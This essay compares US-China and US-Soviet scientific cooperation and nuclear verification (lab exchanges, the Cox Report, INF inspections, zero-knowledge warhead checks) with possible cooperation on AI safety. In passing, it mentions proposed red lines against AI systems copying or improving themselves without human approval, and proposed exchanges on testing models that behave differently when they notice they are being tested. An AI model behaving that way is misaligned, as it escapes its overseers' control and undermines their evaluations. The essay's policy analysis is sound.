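Scientists from rival countries sometimes work together on dangers that their governments can barely discuss. American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists did so in the 1990s, until accusations of espionage ended the work. AI researchers from the two countries now publish together and meet to discuss safety, and they face similar suspicions.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

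*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of the nuclear exchange. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped create the exchange. Critics later accused his laboratory of losing secrets to China, so he has a stake in how people remember the exchange.

In 1984 the United States began training Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards, the measurements and records used to check whether any material is missing. By 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. They laid the foundations of China's safeguards system and applied it first to the country's two nuclear power plants. But when Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, in March 1994, he found security lax or absent. The collapse of the Soviet Union had recently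 put a great deal of bomb material at risk, and he wanted to know whether China's was any safer. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch 2002) cites an estimate that about 14 sites linked to China's weapons programme held significant amounts of bomb-usable material.

In July 1994 the State Department approved a formal exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, describes how it worked in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Only scientists took part in the technical meetings, but six American agencies and White House offices supervised their work. The United States sent China no money, although it was paying for much of a similar programme with Russia.

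Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main project was a demonstration in the summer of 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, in a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it, and the Americans supplied sensors, entry controls and accounting software. The demonstration was meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how the parts could work as one system.

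The laboratories also held a workshop on export controls in August 1997. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend, and one representative concluded that the government "has to listen to us" on critical technologies. China issued new export regulations the same week, so the workshop can't have prompted them, though it may have helped people apply them. The American embassy valued the meeting as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

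Some proposals failed because sharing data risked revealing military secrets. In 1996 the Americans suggested that the two sides jointly record tremors from mining, to help monitors tell them apart from nuclear explosions. The Chinese institute that had analysed the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been.

### The Cox Report

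In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. Three years later a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox was investigating whether satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and it extended its inquiry to the American nuclear laboratories. In its public report of May 1999, the committee said that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It listed "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods, according to an extract on the Arms Control Association's website.

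The case had already become a scandal in March, when the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his treatment. Hecker nevertheless calls Lee's security violations egregious.

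China spied on the American weapons programme, and a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that this had given China classified information and had probably speeded up some of its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*, the government's damage assessment found no evidence that China had obtained blueprints. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, quote a further finding that nobody could determine how much China owed to spying and how much to scientific contacts, publications, leaks to the press or its own research.

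That finding does not settle whether scientific contacts in general did harm. The first workshops of the formal exchange took place after the informant had appeared, so they can't have been the source of the W-88 leak, and Busch says investigators cleared the programme of any part in the espionage. However, informal visits between the laboratories had begun in 1978.

The Livermore laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) says that "elaborate controls" had governed the exchange from the start. Livermore was defending its own work, so criticism from inside the Cox committee carries more weight. John Spratt, a member, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee had relied heavily on a few witnesses and had not checked their testimony with weapons experts at the laboratories.

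Hecker's own experience gives the sceptics some support, because he got an incomplete picture despite having more access than almost any other American. In October 1994 his hosts at the weapons academy told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without his knowledge, China carried out a test. He has since learned from a book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang that the test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. China did not demonstrate an explosive that is hard to set off by accident, an important safety improvement, until its last test in 1996.

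The exchange stopped in 1999, when American agencies and Congress discouraged contact and China cut its ties with the laboratories. When people on both sides tried to revive it a few years later, General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapons programme, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear security agency, persuaded the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial".

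Qian would not give way, because the Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists. Much of the Chinese public believed the report, and some of the men who had built the country's bombs and missiles found that even their friends and relatives thought they had stolen their success. The exchange between weapons scientists never resumed.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

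China asked for the same help and did not get it. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked about the locks, and he took their request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason seems weak, since the treaty treats China as a nuclear-weapon state and a lock is not a weapon. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

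By 1994 Los Alamos scientists had concluded that China relied on strict procedures to prevent accidents because its warheads were not safe by design. Hecker proposed cooperation on weapons safety, but the State Department limited the exchange to non-proliferation and safeguards. He and his colleagues suspected that Russia had by then helped China with locks for its weapons. If they were right, the United States kept nothing from China by refusing, and lost a chance to influence how China protected its weapons.

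RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case of the locks to AI. The United States may again want to protect itself by helping a competitor become safer, and earlier contact between experts can make that help possible. But technical advice on safety might also improve Chinese AI, so RAND thinks it may be wiser to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents instead.

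Many AI safety methods also make models more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and a better product.

### Which AI research rivals could share

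Bucknall and colleagues look for research that avoids this problem. They compare four areas by how far joint work would spread dangerous abilities, help a rival, expose secrets or allow sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | Exposing details of chips and data centres, or hiding a backdoor in the tool |
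| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shaping the rules in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner using it to build stronger models, or tampering with it |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Revealing military secrets and ways to get more out of a model |

They judge the first two areas easier for rivals to share. They rate verification favorably because it usually confirms something a developer has already claimed. If a company says it trained a model on certain data, a verification method can show whether that is true without revealing much more. An evaluation, by contrast, may uncover abilities that even the developer did not know about.

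Testers measuring the most a model can do also need techniques that draw out its best performance. One early technique was to tell a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A rival that learned a technique like this in a joint safety test could use it the same day. A good test for a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress.

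Protocols mostly record shared knowledge. The new incident channel, for example, will need a definition of an AI incident, and agreeing on one requires no access to anyone's model.

The dangers also vary within each area. Rivals could safely work together on tests for false or biased answers and on multilingual tests, where foreign partners are especially useful. Verification is riskier when it depends on chip design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by building verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

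This ranking covers only risks, since the paper does not compare benefits. Protocols contain little that is new, which also limits how much safety they can add. A joint test showing that a model could help design a pathogen would be much riskier, but it might also prevent much more harm. The nuclear exchange is another reason for caution. The Americans saw a study of mining tremors as modest verification research, but the Chinese thought it might expose their test history. A side with something to hide may be unable to explain its objection without revealing the secret.

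### Papers written together

American and Chinese researchers already cooperate without a treaty. They work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country of American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year of their data.

These figures are weaker evidence about trust than they seem. A large majority of American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. A paper with both British and Chinese co-authors counts once for each country, so the national totals overlap. The data also end just as the American chip controls began. They cover only published papers, and AI companies keep much of their most valuable work private.

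In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and benefited developers everywhere. But foreign ventures like this also did much to build up China's technology industry, which many American officials now regret.

### Expert dialogues on AI

Researchers and former officials also meet to discuss policy. Diplomats use "Track I" for official talks and "Track II" for talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments.

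The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a sign of interest in verification. This is hardly independent support for their conclusion, since the paper's authors include Bengio and two people who work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

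The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run a series on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on that subject to discuss shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. In the Tsinghua centre's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Chinese participants in such talks discussed the need for shared terms, the danger of putting AI into early-warning and command systems, and whether Track II is "merely talking".

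There is little evidence that unofficial (Track II) dialogues between scientists have influenced either government. Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons dealt with one of the experts' subjects, but both governments already held that view, so the statement does not show that the experts persuaded anyone. The two governments have not adopted the scientists' red lines. The clearest official use of Track II came in the summer of 2026, when Craig Mundie, who co-chairs one of the dialogues, carried American proposals to Chinese counterparts. He was useful as a messenger, but this does not show that the dialogues changed what either government wanted.

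Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official talks are essential because they show that China's leaders approve, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. At the same event, Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to confine models securely and how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was the right framework for AI, partly because negotiators lack the data they need. The exchanges Sheehan suggested could provide some of that data.

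Track II exchanges can also continue after official contact breaks down. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, has held talks on nuclear security with Chinese organisations since 2018. They met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the US and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official cooperation on nuclear security has lapsed since the centre opened, according to NTI (2026), and the group is trying to keep the experts talking.

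### Preparing agreements or leaking secrets

Supporters of such contacts say they help governments reach agreements later. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, which helped their governments settle how to verify limits on testing. The Chinese exchange had a smaller success. Hecker met the physicist Du Xiangwan in Beijing in 1994, and work between Du and Los Alamos later contributed to a project to secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The two countries improved protection at 11 facilities. But after 1999 the Americans lost direct contact with China's military nuclear sites, so they don't know how much security improved there.

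The risk of leaks is probably greater in AI than in nuclear weapons research. Johnston and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that China could turn stolen information into a new generation of warheads without further nuclear tests, and China had stopped testing in 1996. An AI developer, however, can test a borrowed idea on its own computers at once.

Scientific contact can also provide cover for gathering intelligence. At a Washington banquet in 1979, Agnew chatted with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. The meeting led to an invitation to China and a visit to Lop Nur, where Agnew collected rock samples that Los Alamos wanted for its study of Chinese tests. When another American group visited the site in 1990, three of its five members had links to intelligence work, and the Chinese knew it. Both sides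 were gathering information, and they let the visits continue because they were getting something in return.

The laboratories never established in Washington what the United States had gained from the exchanges. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the Cox Report listed losses without weighing them against benefits. According to a text published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the government had never definitively assessed either. Brooks therefore had no agreed record to point to when Qian asked for the word "beneficial". Scientists planning an exchange on AI safety could record from the start what they shared and what each side learned, and have both governments sign the record every year. If someone later accused them of leaking a secret, investigators could at least check whether the record mentioned it.

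## Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

The first proposal to control the atomic bomb came in 1946, but American and Soviet inspectors did not enter each other's missile bases until 1988. In between, the two governments signed several important agreements, mostly by limiting only what each could check from outside the other's territory. Inspections began after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, and the inspectors on both sides were still suspicious when they arrived. The early agreements therefore did not depend on trust, and the later ones required much less of it than people tend to remember.

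### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control every dangerous atomic activity and would license and inspect all the others. Once the authority was in place, nobody would build more bombs and the United States would destroy those it had, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

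Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His treaty would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and "provide for destruction of existing stores", in the words of a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Each plan ordered the steps so that the other side took the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs and could stop the process. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the United States refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls because it was withdrawing its forces from Europe while Soviet forces stayed.

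The commission's majority also wanted no government to be able to veto the control agency's work, but the Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes at the UN, would not give up its veto.

Soviet archives show that Moscow worried about seeming to oppose inspection. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned his government that its "passive defense" at the UN looked like a rejection of all verification. Weeks later, Stalin approved Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's request to call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes these cables, doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb,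 and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

On 31 December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the proposals with its veto in the Security Council. It later offered to let prohibition and control begin simultaneously, according to a record in the National Library of New Zealand. This would have settled the dispute over which came first, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. Better terms would probably have failed too, so the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence about mistrust than its fame suggests.

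### Three inspections or seven

The next long argument was about underground nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect a large explosion but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In August 1960 it suggested 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in TIME. Two months later the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks after 353 meetings.

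After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried again to negotiate a nuclear test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that he dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but would accept only two or three a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven in February. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, adds that Khrushchev had just hinted he might withdraw his own offer.

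The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that foreign instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors visited the sites of some of them at random. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of visiting its site, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one of their sites would be about 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. Three inspections would therefore give some protection against a testing programme but very little against a single test. Real inspectors would do better than this if they chose the most suspicious tremors, and worse if they could not find the evidence at the site.

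By April 1963, the two sides were only one or two inspections a year apart. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could have closed that gap. The Kennedy administration could not agree internally on how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and for Moscow, admitting any inspectors at all was a much bigger step than allowing a few more.

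Negotiators avoided the problem of inspecting for underground tests by leaving those tests out of the treaty. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect such tests from far away. With underground tests excluded, negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in 12 days in July 1963, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and Britain had proposed a ban of this kind in August 1962, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did not end the arms race, because both countries continued testing underground.

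### Counting from space

The first limits on the weapons themselves also did not provide for inspectors. In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I accords, one capping long-range missiles and the other missile defences. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other sensors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the accords formally authorised no other monitoring.

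Satellites can detect missile silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers, which each country could verify, rather than warheads. Both countries stayed within the limits but continued the arms race by fitting more warheads to each missile, so the number of weapons each could fire at the other rose.

Monitoring by satellite also requires some cooperation from the country being observed. Later treaties banned jamming satellites or hanging nets over mobile missiles, and some required crews to open the roofs of shelters so that satellites could photograph the inside. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty, recalled that non-interference was among the easiest points to settle. A state that knows it is already being observed by satellite gives up little by agreeing not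 to hide its weapons.

Some agreements work without much checking. A 2002 treaty on long-range weapons had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not be confident of detecting Russian violations once an older treaty's inspections lapsed, but they expected Russia to comply because a bigger arsenal was expensive to maintain. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and AI also relies on each side having its own reasons to comply.

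### The breakthrough of 1987

The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was their first arms control agreement with intrusive inspections.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how the Soviet Union came to drop its demand that any deal on these missiles depend on limits to long-range weapons and missile defence. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, urged him to negotiate on the missiles separately. Yakovlev wrote that the right wing was running the American administration, that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan, and that only a major new initiative would produce an agreement before Reagan left office.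 He based little of his argument on Soviet security. The next day the Politburo agreed to separate the missiles from the other issues.

In March the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviets surprised them by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz deeper verification than Washington was prepared for. The Americans then retreated to the narrower demands that Coe and Vaynman describe. TIME reported that a Soviet spokesman publicly praised the softer American position. For four decades the United States had been able to call for openness without facing the consequences, because it could count on the Soviets to refuse.

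Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought that the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust, which made the treaty possible. The offer of inspection created that trust. A government that plans to hide missiles has every reason to refuse inspectors, so accepting them was evidence about Soviet intentions even before any inspections took place. Gorbachev also gave up 239 new SS-23 missiles, although the Soviets put their range at only 400 kilometres, below the range the treaty covered. His own officers criticised him for it, which made the concession more convincing abroad.

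A Soviet official told reporters in August 1988 that American teams had carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks. After the initial count, each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. A team could have at most ten members and had 24 hours for its inspection, and the host country had to get it to the site within nine hours. The host country's escorts watched everything, and both team chiefs signed the report before the inspectors left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

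Many of the missiles were based in allied countries, so those countries also had to consent to the inspections, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains. An AI agreement would raise the same problem, since American companies run data centres in many countries and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

### Watching a factory gate

It was easier to verify that the Soviet Union had destroyed its banned missiles than that it had stopped making them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, at a plant in Votkinsk that had also assembled the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest outward difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans feared that SS-20s would leave the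 plant in SS-25 canisters.

The INF Treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live outside the gate of a Soviet missile plant for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and measure anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but they could never enter the plant. They could also X-ray the railcars and have a canister opened at random eight times a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the reciprocal arrangement at Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors watched a factory that had made rocket motors for American missiles.

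This design reduced the trade-off between transparency and security because inspectors measured what came out without seeing how it was made. The inspectors were still distrustful: one American there said, "Everything is suspect", and that it was up to the Soviets to prove otherwise. The Soviets were wary too. The Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving. The Soviets often refused these requests and always kept an escort with them.

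The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to the X-ray system, CargoScan, over matters such as how the Americans stored the data. On 1 March they refused to let the inspectors scan a railcar carrying a missile. The Americans watched the railcar for eight days before the Soviets moved it out, and two more railcars also left unscanned. The Americans photographed the first railcar and used their right to have its canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days the experts agreed on changes to the procedure, and the scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

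The dispute could have looked like proof of cheating, but it stayed manageable partly because the inspectors had another way to check the missile and partly because the treaty gave both sides a forum for complaints. Good relations in 1990 also helped, so the same rules might not have been enough if relations had been worse.

Converted missile bases posed a similar problem, because an SS-25 canister in the field might contain an SS-20. Inspectors checked by measuring fast neutrons, which pass through a canister wall. The two missiles gave off different neutron patterns because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each kind and recorded benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. Later teams took readings outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50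 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened whatever its reading, so fooling the detector would not have been enough to hide an SS-20.

### The experiments of 1988

The other breakthrough concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both countries had signed in 1974 and said they were observing. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Through most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the accusation largely to a mistake about geology.

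Seismologists estimate a test's yield, q, from its magnitude, M, with the formula

M = A + B log q + correction.

The American formula for estimating an explosion's size from its seismic signal was based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the signal. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. Without a correction for this difference, a legal Soviet test could look like a violation. American officials had known about the problem since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's reviewers accepted the need for a correction but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results were consistent with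 testing up to the limit, with normal scatter around it.

Officials then presented the remaining uncertainty as an opportunity to cheat. The method they cited was accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a country that exploded 300 kilotons would have only about one chance in 40 of getting a reading of 150 or less, and the same chance of getting one above 600. Combining independent methods could also improve accuracy. Two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, and three to within about 1.5.

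Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement from a distance. In 1987 the two governments decided to try both methods at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment.

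On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada set off only to test methods of measuring yield. The American method, CORRTEX, reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had recorded 140 kilotons, as planned, and that the United States had not violated the treaty. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and both readings were within CORRTEX's claimed accuracy of 30 percent. They had drawn the opposite conclusion from similarly uncertain measurements of Soviet tests.

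The return experiment took place at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September, with the American cable beside the bomb. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone.

The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the contact with American physicists mattered more than the procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. But the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records that intelligence agents travelled with both delegations and that the Soviet visitors made some of the Nevada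 workers uneasy.

The US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. People who want AI experts to cooperate often cite the experiment as a model, but Van der Vink and Paine are less admiring. CORRTEX requires a cable beside a bomb whose location is known, so it cannot find secret tests, as a complete ban would require. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because of this limitation, since arguing about it would slow the movement towards a ban. The White House had also rejected a plan for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked Soviet data.

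Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted a test ban and had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986. He was hardly neutral, but the stations support his case because Moscow was willing to admit instruments that Washington declined to send. Some of the mistrust about testing was a real fear of cheating, but some was a convenient argument for people who wanted to go on testing and would not have been satisfied by any measurement. Coe and Vaynman's view that better monitoring would satisfy domestic hawks does not fit this episode well.

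### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Verifying the missile treaties mostly meant counting missiles and launchers. Under New START, inspectors also counted the warheads on a missile, but a soft cover hid the warheads' shape. If an object under the cover was not a warhead, the hosts could say so, and the inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that it was not nuclear.

Confirming that an object is not a warhead reveals very little. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) rehearsed this kind of check in 2023 at Menzingen, Switzerland. Its *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes an imaginary agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain military bases. The inspectors used satellite images and radiation measurements to confirm that the items they found were non-nuclear.

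A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need inspectors to confirm that an object on its way to the dismantling plant was a real warhead and not a fake. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it could also reveal how to build the weapon. One remedy is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with a stored standard and shows only a green or red light. Both sides must then trust the device, but the host worries that it secretly stores data, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

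Zero-knowledge methods are meant to remove the need for that trust. They are based on an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a host says that two sealed boxes hold the same number of marbles but will not say how many. If the number is 37, the host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two jars. The inspector decides which jar goes with which box, and a machine counts the marbles in each pair. Both totals are 100, so the inspector learns that the boxes match but not how many marbles they hold.

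Suppose the host cheats, and one box holds 37 and the other 30. The host could fill the jars with 63 and 70 so that both totals come to 100, but the inspector chooses which jar goes with which box. Half the time the inspector will choose the other pairing, which gives totals of 107 and 93. The host therefore has a one-in-two chance of passing one round and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten rounds with fresh jars.

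In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to use neutrons to check that a warhead is real without revealing its design. A neutron beam passes through the object onto a grid of detectors. The host country loads the detectors beforehand with the reverse of the image that a real warhead would leave, so a real warhead produces a uniform image and a fake leaves a visible pattern. In 2016 a Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without recording the arrangements. The detectors contained no electronics that either side could have rigged.

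That demonstration was done on metal cubes, and nobody has used the method to enforce a treaty. The method also proves only that two objects match, so inspectors need at least one warhead that they already believe is real. They might choose it at random from a missile on duty, since a country would be very unlikely to put fake warheads on its own nuclear missiles. Inspectors would then have to trust only that this warhead is real.

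### What became of the treaties

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Tests except underground | Remote sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other sensors | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites and other sensors | United States withdrew in 2002 |
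| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic and, from 1990, on-site measurement | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, factory monitoring, satellites | Ended in August 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range weapons | Inspections, factory monitoring, satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range weapons | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

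Baker finds no known major failure of detection under the three treaties with extensive inspections. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American monitoring, mostly by satellites and other national means, seems to have been good enough to detect the missile. But detection did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States eventually left the treaty. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the same missiles.

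New START shows how much inspection depends on politics, even when both countries' inspectors have decades of experience. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

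### China's refusal

China has never accepted a negotiated limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. When the first Trump administration invited it to join talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen. The United States and Russia each had more than ten times as many warheads as China. China has since expanded its arsenal quickly, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that it had more than 600 warheads. In August 2025 the foreign ministry was still calling China's inclusion in three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic".

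China's objection is partly about fairness, since a freeze would lock in its inferiority. It is also about the trade-off between transparency and security, which is more severe for a small arsenal. A country with thousands of warheads can tell its rival where many of them are and still expect to have enough left after an attack to retaliate. A smaller force depends more on the enemy not knowing where to aim, so the inspections that reassured Washington and Moscow would be more dangerous for Beijing.

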